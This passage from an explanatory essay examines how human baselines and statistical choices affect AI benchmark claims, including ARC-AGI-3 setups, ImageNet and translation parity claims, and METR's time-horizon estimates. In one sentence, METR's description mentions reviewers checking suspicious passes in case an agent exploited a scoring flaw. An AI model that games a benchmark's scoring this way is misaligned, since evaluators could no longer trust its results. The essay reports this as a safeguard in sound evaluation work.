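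Five computer science undergraduates at University College London played every case. They scored 0.89, 1.29, 1.55, 1.61 and 1.80, averaging 1.43. GPT-4.1 scored 1.45 and GPT-5 scored 2.10. Leelawat and Griffin assumed that human scores follow a normal distribution, which put GPT-4.1 at the 53rd percentile and GPT-5 at the 98th. They then bootstrapped the results, resampling people, questions and model runs separately and together.

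| Source of variation | GPT-5, 95% interval | GPT-4.1, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93 to 100 | 1 to 82 |
| Questions | 90 to 100 | 34 to 71 |
| Model runs | 96 to 98 | 45 to 61 |
| All three | 86 to 100 | 0 to 91 |

Reporting only the interval from repeated model runs would make GPT-5's position look almost certain. Including all three sources of uncertainty lowers the bottom of the interval by ten percentile points. For GPT-4.1, the full interval covers nearly the whole human range except the very top, although Leelawat and Griffin describe the model as performing at average human level.

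Even the interval from 86 to 100 depends on assuming that human scores are normally distributed. GPT-5 scored above all five people, so the data include no one near the 98th percentile to compare it with. Without that assumption, we know only that GPT-5 beat all five people. A player at only the 55th percentile would beat five randomly chosen people about 5% of the time, so at the 95% level, the ranking alone rules out only positions below about the 55th percentile. To be placed above the 95th percentile this way, a model would have to beat 59 out of 59 people.

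The 98th percentile figure uses the average and spread of the five scores as if they were the true values for all such students. If scores are normally distributed, allowing for the error in both gives a 92% chance that another student would score below GPT-5.

The data are better suited to comparing the two models than to ranking either one among people. GPT-5 leads GPT-4.1 by 0.65 points. Leelawat and Griffin estimate a standard error of 0.17 for a single run of one model, which implies about 0.24 for the difference between two models. The lead is about 2.7 times that, and the human sample does not affect it.

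They also label the top 5% of human scores "expert" level. This means the top 5% of students like these five, since no detectives or experienced players took part. The students had no time limit and were paid for their time. Those who took longer tended to score higher, so a strict limit would probably have lowered the human baseline.

### When the winner depends on the budget

METR's RE-Bench, a 2024 test of AI research engineering, gave people and AI agents the same tasks with different time budgets. The agents did better with two hours and people did better with eight, so the crossover point for those agents lay between two and eight hours. Those agents are long out of date, but the result shows why a claim that AI beats experts is incomplete without a time budget, since two-hour attempts alone and eight-hour attempts alone would have supported opposite conclusions.

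*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much computation people and AI models needed to reach the same result. The benchmark has eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The person or model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent, the same for every participant, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a type of AI chip, and up to 120 hours in total.

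The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 chip-hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, or about a factor of two in either direction.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with recent experience at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They had at least two experts per task and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. If each expert attempted one task, Opus 5.5 was compared with the best of about three people on each task, not the best of 24.

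The multiplier depends on how many experts attempt each task. Suppose experts' efficiency typically varies by a factor of two (a standard deviation of 0.3 on a log10 scale). The best of ten experts would then be about 1.6 times as efficient as the best of three, on average, so a multiplier of 2.3 would fall to about 1.4 with ten experts per task. The published interval doesn't cover this uncertainty, because the bootstrap resamples tasks and model runs but keeps the same human baseline.

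A multiplier near 1 does not prove that a model and the experts are equally efficient. Claude Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.78, so it could have been less than half as efficient as the experts or nearly twice as efficient.

The attempts also differed in cost, even though both sides had the same amount of computation. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip and all the AI agents involved, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123, mostly because of the expert's pay. Comparing them at equal cost would probably favour the model more, because a developer could run it 32 times for the price of one human attempt and keep the best result. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so the study did not measure what an expert and a model could achieve together.

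The tasks favour models in one respect, because each has a fast and reliable scoring function. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld this function from two models on four of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, which would change whether the model or the experts came out ahead. But with only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The experts had also worked with the scoring function, and would probably have done worse without it.

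The rate of progress also depends on the measure. Since December 2025, the leading models' compute multiplier has doubled about every 3 months. The quality of their final results, relative to the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. One likely reason is that scores improve slowly late in a long attempt. If an expert's last 20 hours of computation raise the score by 1%, a model that is 1% ahead can reach the expert's final score 20 hours sooner. A small difference in quality then corresponds to a large difference in computation. Similarly, a small change in the gap between two nearly parallel scaling curves can move their crossing point a long way.

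Jaffe and Sherburn measured what they call "experimental research taste", which excludes the choice of which problems to work on. Tests that include that choice give less favourable results for AI. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with the papers that researchers in four fields later published. The proposals matched the papers much less closely than the papers matched one another. The models were better at finding the directions a field was pursuing than at turning them into concrete approaches. However, this measure treats human choices as correct, so a good idea that nobody else pursued would count against the model.

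Anthropic tested a similar ability with TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. For each pair, the model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the preferred answers 77% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the model's 95% interval is about 50% to 70%, so its score was clearly below the human estimate but not clearly above chance.

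The human figure depends heavily on how Anthropic collected the judgements. The researchers who rated the proposals discussed their scores and revised them, and Anthropic kept only the judgements they were confident about. Without those steps, agreement with other researchers was 53%, close to guessing. The models could not discuss their answers. The benchmark therefore compares models with a higher standard than one researcher's first impression.

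### How the test setup changes ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve 100% of the games. The designers tested 486 members of the public, with ten people trying each game, and kept a game only if at least two of the ten solved it completely.

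The 100% figure describes the games, so we can infer little from it about how the average person did. If exactly two of the ten people had solved each game, the average person would have solved 20% of the games, and the figure would still be 100%. The actual average is higher, since six or more people solved many of the games.

A score of 100% for a model means something else again. For each level that a model completes, the score is

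(human actions / model actions)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The baseline is roughly the median among people who completed the level, so a model at 100% does about as well as a typical successful player. This is better than the average person, because the baseline excludes people who got stuck, but worse than the best players.

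When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Scores have since risen quickly, but they depend heavily on what a model retains between moves. In the standard setup, it retains only the notes it writes. An adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
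|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI produced the higher one using two settings of its own programming interface. The GPT-6 Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the adapter to reach 100%. The 70.3% is a November figure from ARC Prize, quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

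ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on 55 private games, and its average score differed by 37 points between the two setups. Sampling error can't explain a gap this large. Even if the model had scored either 0 or 100% on every game, the standard error of its average in the standard setup would be only 6.5 points. A confidence interval calculated from the 55 games would not account for the effect of the setup.

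The setup can also change which model is ahead. Claude Opus 5's score of 30.2% was well above GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the standard setup but below Sol's score with OpenAI's settings. The amount of reasoning also matters, but much more in the standard setup than with the adapter. GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard setup, and at least 98.4% at both effort levels with the adapter.

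The adapted setup is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because human players remember the reasoning behind their earlier moves, and a model that loses its reasoning after every move is at a disadvantage. The standard setup is more useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions, although it can also handicap some of them.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, excludes setups built for the benchmark but accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer, provided developers report the settings and the cost. An early experiment shows why he excludes custom-built setups. Researchers built one around Claude Opus 4.6 after studying a few of the public games. On a variant of one game, the setup raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The higher score partly measured the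 researchers' work on the setup.

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with general-purpose settings. ARC Prize found that the model used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, which is good evidence that it plays these games more efficiently than a typical successful player. The score does not show how far ahead the model is, because ARC Prize caps the score for each game at 100%.

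## Human-parity claims that were later re-examined

Other researchers have since re-measured human performance for several well-known claims of human parity. In some cases, the choice of people or scoring rule changed the result by far more than the margin behind the original claim.

### ImageNet and the 5.1% human error rate

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its annual competition, systems sorted 100,000 test photographs into 1,000 categories. A system could name five categories per photograph and made an error only if the official label was not among them. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error rate of 4.94%, below the published human rate of 5.1%, and presented this as the first result to surpass human-level performance on the task.

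*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reported the human figure. One annotator practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 test photographs at about one a minute, with 13 example pictures of each category to consult. That annotator's error rate was 5.1%. A second annotator practised on only 100 photographs, labelled 258, and had an error rate of 12.0%. Nearly half of the second annotator's errors came from failing to notice that the right category was on the list.

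The human error rate of 5.1% was measured on 1,500 photographs, so sampling error alone gives it a 95% interval from about 4.0% to 6.2%. The 0.16-point lead in He et al. corresponds to about two photographs in 1,500. They also had to combine six models to reach 4.94%, while their best single model had an error rate of 5.71% on a separate set of photographs.

This sampling error hardly affects the date of the crossover, because systems were improving so quickly. The winning error rate fell from 6.7% in 2014 to 3.57% in 2015, passing both ends of the interval. The choice of human baseline matters much more:

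| Human baseline | Error rate | First competition winner with a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator with 100 practice photographs | 12.0% | 2013 (11.7%) |
| Annotator with 500 practice photographs | 5.1% | 2015 (3.57%) |
| At least one of the two is right | 2.4% | 2017 (2.25%) |

The top and bottom rows are rough because they are based on 258 and 204 photographs that were easier than average for the 2014 winner. The later winning rates come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook that still gives about 5% as the error rate of "a trained human".

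Kaiming He and colleagues warned that their result did not show that machines are generally better than people at recognizing objects. Machines still made obvious mistakes with everyday objects.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, measured human accuracy much more thoroughly. Five of the paper's authors trained for about two months, wrote a guide to the categories, and had 100 example pictures of each. They then labelled 1,000 of the original ImageNet photographs and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, a newer set that four of the paper's authors had helped collect in nearly the same way. People and models gave one answer per photograph, and an answer counted as correct if it named the category of anything in the picture.

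| | Original photographs | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five people, lowest to highest | 91.9% to 97.3% | 91.1% to 96.7% |
| Best model | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Best person, inanimate objects only | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Best model, inanimate objects only | 95.0% | 89.1% |

The five people were 3 to 9 percentage points more accurate than the models of early 2015. By this measure, the claim of superhuman performance was about five years early. The best model in 2020 beat two of the five people on the original photographs but none on ImageNetV2. People did worst on animals. Of the ten photographs that all five people got wrong, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey.

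Three of the five labelers had reviewed the test photographs earlier, which could have helped them, although they then stayed away from the data for six months. The two who had never seen the photographs scored 95.7% and 97.3% on the original set, also above the best model. The study does not show that the earlier 5.1% human error rate was measured incorrectly, because Shankar and colleagues changed both the training and the scoring rule. The earlier rule allowed five guesses, which makes some distinctions trivial. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so anyone who recognizes a turtle can name all five.

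Faulty labels can also make a model look worse than it is. For *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), five reviewers examined all 676 apparent mistakes that a large model had made on Shankar's labels. They judged that in 298 cases (44%), the model was right, the answer was unclear or the label was at fault. This raised the model's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. That is above the best person's 97.3%, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because a review limited to apparent mistakes can only raise a score. About 41% of the remaining mistakes would be obvious to a person who knew the categories.

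Estimates of the share of wrong labels have risen over time. Russakovsky and colleagues found about 0.3% in their sample. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, estimated at least 6% for the validation photographs, which most researchers use for testing. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), estimated about 12% for the same photographs after revising many category definitions. It also found that a third of the photographs have more than one valid label.

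The most accurate of the ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested scored 91.4% on the new labels with a single guess. Human standards independent of the models are now hard to find. On difficult photographs where GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators, the annotators accepted or incorporated its answer about half the time. Volkov and colleagues conclude that people and models working together produce better labels than either alone.

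### Conversational speech

In 2016, Microsoft researchers reported that professional transcribers had an error rate of 5.9% on Switchboard, a standard set of recorded telephone conversations, and that their system did about as well. IBM researchers measured transcribers again in 2017 and got 5.1%. IBM's system had an error rate of 5.5%, so it was better than people by Microsoft's measurement and worse by IBM's. Later that year, Microsoft reported a system that reached 5.1%.

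The stricter baseline delayed parity by less than a year, again because systems were improving quickly. Both figures depend on how the transcribers worked, since people make fewer errors when they can replay a recording and have a colleague check their work. The claim also applied only to telephone conversations of this kind, not to other settings such as noisy meetings.

### Chinese-to-English news translation

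In 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. Their raters scored sentences one at a time. The team defined parity as no statistically significant difference between human and machine scores, which does not establish that the two are equal.

Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk had professional translators compare the system's output with human translations. The translators preferred the human versions more strongly when they read whole documents than when they read isolated sentences. A rater who sees one sentence at a time can't notice, for example, that the system has translated the same name in two ways.

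Antonio Toral and colleagues found that some of the Chinese source articles had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler and easier to translate again. When the researchers used only articles originally written in Chinese, the human translations ranked above the machine translations. Professional translators distinguished human from machine translations better than non-experts did. The human translations also contained errors, which made them easier for a machine to match.

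### Language-understanding leaderboards

SuperGLUE is a set of ten English-language tests, including one that asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues (2023) reviewed its public ranking and found the human baseline in eighth place. The leading systems beat it on six of the ten tests. On two versions of SQuAD, a reading test, the best systems outscored people by 8.3 and 4.1 points.

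Tedeschi and colleagues found many weaknesses in the human scores. On six of the SuperGLUE tests, the human score was based on the majority vote of five online workers on just 100 questions, while systems answered the full test. On another, workers earned about $3.60 an hour, which may have discouraged careful work. One SQuAD baseline was calculated by comparing a single worker's answer with those of two others, so it probably underestimated human ability. Some official answers were also wrong or ambiguous, and systems can learn patterns from the training data that lead them to those answers, which people can't do.

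Testing people on a random subset of the questions makes the human score less precise, but not systematically too low. On the yes-or-no questions, people scored 89.0% and the best system 92.4%. Because people answered only 100 questions, the 95% interval for the system's lead runs from about -3 to +10 points. On a test of whether one statement follows from another, people scored 93.6% on 500 examples and the best system scored 96.0%, a lead just large enough to be statistically significant.

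Some choices favoured people, such as using a majority vote as the human score, which sets a higher standard than the average worker. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the human score was an average instead, and people still led by 80.0% to 77.7%.

Stronger objections concern how the systems reached their scores. BERT, a language model, came close to human accuracy on some tests by relying on particular words and sentence patterns. When researchers wrote examples where those cues were misleading, its accuracy fell to chance or below. Another model, BART, correctly answered 76% of the questions in a general-knowledge test, but less than 2% of those where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data.

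Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman language ability, but that without properly designed experiments, nobody could claim that people were still better either. Their review included tests on which people clearly led, such as mathematical word problems, where people scored 87% and the best system scored 54.2%. Mathematics is no longer a safe example of human superiority, because OpenAI's newest models have produced groundbreaking results in it.

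### Certifying a superhuman classifier

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, reached a more favourable conclusion about some earlier language systems. Benchmarks usually treat human labels as the truth, so a model loses a point when it corrects a human mistake. Xu and colleagues instead assumed that every question has an unobserved true answer, and worked out what agreement between annotators implies about the annotators' accuracy.

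Suppose each annotator is right with probability p. Two annotators agree whenever both are right. If one being right makes it at least as likely that the other is right, both are right with a probability of at least p². Therefore

p ≤ √(probability that two annotators agree)

If pairs of annotators agree on 81% of questions, their average accuracy can be at most about 90%.

Xu and colleagues used the share of questions on which the model agrees with the combined human label, such as a majority vote, as a lower limit on the model's true accuracy. This limit holds if, whenever the combined label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the true answer than any particular wrong one. They call a model superhuman if its lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit. They calculated a confidence level using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from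 the true average.

They applied the method to SST-2, a dataset for classifying the opinion in a sentence as positive or negative, and SNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Test | Model | Upper limit for average annotator | Lower limit for model | Confidence that the model is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | StructBERT | 93.9% | 97.1% | 0.62 |
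| SNLI | Pretrained Transformer (2018) | 87.9% | 89.9% | 0.93 |
| SNLI | SemBERT | 87.9% | 91.9% | 0.9999 |

On a five-category version of the opinion test, no model qualified: the limit for people was 66.0% and the best model's was 59.1%.

The upper limits in the table are approximations. Xu and colleagues proved a higher limit, 90.4% for SNLI, which also counts each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. With that limit, the confidence score for SemBERT falls to about 0.7 and the 2018 model no longer qualifies. But the proven limit is probably higher than necessary, because the approximation is too low only if annotators differ in accuracy. If the accuracies of five annotators had a standard deviation of 5 points, the approximate SNLI limit would be too low by less than a tenth of a point.

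The assumption about the model's mistakes is a more serious weakness. Suppose 6% of the human labels are wrong. A model that is always right would agree with 94% of the labels. A model that repeats every human mistake and is right on 96% of the other questions would agree with 96.2% of the labels, although its true accuracy is 90.2%. Models trained on labels from similar annotators could well copy some of their mistakes, and the 0.9999 does not account for this risk.

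Xu and colleagues tested both assumptions on two tasks with known answers, in which ten online workers and a vision model had to find the most common colour or shape in a picture. The assumptions held, but each task had only 100 pictures, and the vision models had learned from correct answers instead of human labels. They recommend collecting a small set of reliably correct answers to check the assumptions on other tasks.

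The certification result and the criticism of leaderboards are compatible. SemBERT may well have labelled SNLI sentence pairs more accurately than the average annotator, even if it relied on cues that would fail elsewhere. The certificate covers only that task and does not compare SemBERT with an expert or a majority vote.

### What the cases have in common

The claims about images, speech and translation were right about the direction of progress but too early or too broad. For ImageNet, it would have been accurate to claim more narrowly that in 2015 a combination of six models had about the same error rate as one trained annotator when both could make five guesses per photograph.

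Human scores also improve with preparation. The ImageNet annotator with more practice made less than half as many errors per photograph as the other, and Shankar's team prepared for weeks. Differences between the individuals may explain part of that gap, but a claim of "human level" performance is still unclear unless it states how much training the people had.

A weak human baseline can make parity appear too early or too late. Low pay and rushed work lower the human score, so the model appears to reach parity earlier. Wrong labels can delay parity, because a model that is more accurate than the people who wrote the labels loses points for some correct answers. When a model's measured error rate is close to the share of wrong labels, researchers have to check the disputed answers before they can say whether the model or the humans are more accurate.

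## Estimates of the task length at which AI succeeds half the time

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed with a given probability. It is one of the best-documented threshold estimates in AI. METR publishes its data and code and has examined the weaknesses of its method.

A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system can count as a long task, because each fix reveals the next problem.

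### How METR calculates a time horizon

The suite that METR used from January 2026 has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people between one second and about 30 hours. For most tasks, METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to make timed attempts. It uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so times of 2 and 8 hours give 4 hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate. The AI agent attempts each task six to eight times, and each attempt passes or fails. Reviewers check suspicious passes by hand, in case the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring.

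For each AI model, METR then fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p - 1)^(1/β)

At a 50% success rate, the term in brackets is 1, so the horizon is h. At 80%, the term is 1/4, so the horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

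Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.56, which is similar to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6. Then (1/4)^(1/0.56) is 0.084, and the 80% horizon is about one hour. The same curve gives these success rates:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 99% |
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 90% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |
| 144 hours | 20% |

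Near the 50% point, doubling the task length lowers success by only about ten percentage points. An error of five points in the success rate therefore changes the estimated task length for 50% success by a factor of 1.4.

Earlier models had steeper curves. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the paper that introduced the method, found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.86. At that slope, the same five-point error changes the horizon by a factor of only 1.26. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope below about 0.36 in the units used here. At a slope of 0.36, the 80% horizon is 47 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and the time a task takes humans is a poor predictor of whether a model will succeed.

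METR chooses h and β to make the recorded passes and failures as probable as possible. It weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a single unrelated task rather than 16 times.

In each round of its bootstrap, METR redraws task families, then tasks within each chosen family, then attempts within each chosen task, and recalculates the weights.

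Resampling only the attempts would give intervals that are far too narrow, because an agent that passes a task once usually passes it again. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) measured this dependence in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. The roughly 1,800 attempts per model therefore contain much less information than attempts at 1,800 separate tasks would.

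A model can also succeed consistently on some tasks close to its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How the intervals widened

In December 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an uncertainty interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The 80% horizon was 27 minutes. METR attributed the high upper limit to limited data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Only 14 of the 170 tasks in METR's suite at the time took people eight hours or more.

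The January suite raised the number of long tasks to 31. METR reported that this cut the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. The improvement did not hold for the next strong model. The first four rows below are January figures, and the last is the estimate for Opus 4.6 that Lee cites.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
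| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5 to 66 h | 5.5 |

The upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. It comes from resampled datasets in which the model happened to fail few long tasks, so the fitted curve crossed 50% success beyond the range of the data. The suite was saturated, meaning it had too few tasks that the model could not do.

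On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, predicted that colleagues might struggle to build software tasks that could measure agents' true horizons through the end of 2026. Agents had already done some very well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a browser or a C compiler. The results were imperfect but better than a naive reading of the measured horizons would have suggested.

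The change of suite also allowed a check of the older intervals. Of the seven models for which METR lists estimates on both suites, six had new estimates inside their old intervals. The exception was a version of GPT-4, whose estimate fell from 8.5 minutes (interval 4.0 to 16.1) to 3.6 minutes. One miss in seven would be unremarkable if the suites were unrelated, but they shared 155 tasks, some of them revised, which should have kept the estimates closer together.

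The estimated doubling time of horizons also fell, from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023. METR had no fixed rule for selecting the new tasks, so it thinks they probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused its old horizon estimates for the earliest models.

### METR's analysis of its own choices

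In March 2026, METR recalculated its results with different modelling choices because of a mistake. The fitting software had included a penalty on steep slopes (regularization), which made every curve too shallow. A strong model passes most tasks in the suite, and a shallow curve can fit those results only by crossing 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons.

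The shape of the curve causes a similar problem even without the penalty. A steep logistic curve implies that a strong model almost never fails a very short task. In the example above, changing the slope from 0.56 to 1 would lower the predicted failure rate on one-minute tasks from 2.5% to 0.14%. Real models sometimes fail such tasks, so the fitted curve has to be shallower to account for those failures.

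METR demonstrated the effect by counting all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes as passes. This made the model's record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had therefore been raising that estimate by about three hours. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

METR tried about a dozen alternatives, including curves that allow for occasional failures at any task length and smooth fits with no set formula. Reasonable choices lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR compared the approaches by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted best, so estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information.

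The choice of tasks mattered even more for Opus 4.6. METR has published about 15% of its tasks, and developers could in principle train on them. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by 5% to 10%. For Opus 4.6, it cut the horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of that drop came from the five RE-Bench tasks on AI research engineering, so five of the 228 tasks accounted for several hours of the estimate. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of them, where Opus 4.5 never had. On three others, the success rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks showed no sign that the model had memorized them. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at optimization problems, which make up RE-Bench.

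Errors in the human times also push the estimates for top models upward. If many tasks really take eight hours but their recorded times vary widely around that figure, the tasks recorded at 20 or 30 hours will include many eight-hour tasks with overestimated times. METR's estimates are open to this error because it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When it capped every task at eight hours, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10% to 15%.

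A second method, called SIMEX, adds more random noise to the human times, measures how much the horizon changes, and extrapolates backward to estimate the horizon without noise. It lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36%. The method is rough, because adding about as much noise as the data already contained sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. Overall, METR judged that noise might account for about 30% of the top models' 50% horizons, but that anything from 0% to 60% was possible.

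| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 11 h 59 min |
| Noise removed, one slope for all models | 7 h 51 min |
| Noise removed, standard curve | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Noise removed, curve from survival analysis | 6 h 49 min |
| Noise removed, private tasks only | 5 h 20 min |

All these figures fall in the lower part of the published interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR still considered the largest source of uncertainty to be the choice of tasks, which the bootstrap already covers.

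### When ten times as long is not ten times as hard

METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time the task takes humans, so that going from 3 to 30 minutes is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They then used a flexible curve to describe how a task's estimated difficulty depended on human time.

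The curve was close to a straight line at most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 30-minute tasks were only slightly harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A flat stretch also makes the horizon less certain. A model's horizon is the human time at which task difficulty equals the model's ability. Where difficulty barely changes with human time, a small error in the estimated ability causes a large error in the horizon. For several models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates differed substantially from the standard ones, and some fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

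Nguyen and Fithian checked their approach by dividing the task families into five groups, predicting each group from the other four, and scoring the predictions in 12 ways. Both of their statistical models did better than a straight-line version of METR's method on all 12 scores, and that version did better than METR's original method on 11. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons in or near the flat stretch, so it gives less reason to revise the estimates for recent AI models.

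Nguyen and Fithian also used item-response theory to give each AI model an ability score that depends less directly on human times than a time horizon does. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published estimates, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how fast general ability on these tasks has grown, while the hours and minutes on its vertical axis are less reliable.

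The analysis assumed that the tasks represent real work and that METR measured the human times well. Its main warning is that nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising steadily for tasks longer than 30 hours, and a method that assumes a straight line can't detect another flat or steep stretch.

### Errors in the human times

METR's standard analysis treats the human time for each task as exact, even though many of the times come from a small number of attempts, others are guesses, and people who tried and failed are left out. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carries these uncertainties through to the time horizons and their growth over time.

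Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. Random uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model's 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

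If every recorded human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon also doubles. On a logarithmic scale, this moves the whole trend line up without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same.

Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Suppose three people attempt a task, one finishes in four hours, and the others give up after ten. The standard method records four hours, although the typical person would need more than ten. This correction moves horizons in the opposite direction from METR's adjustment for noise. Lowering a horizon by 30% and then raising it by 28% to 47% leaves it between 10% lower and 3% higher than it started. This estimate is rough because the two corrections come from separate analyses and may overlap, but it is a reason not to treat the lower figures for Opus 4.6 as the true ones.

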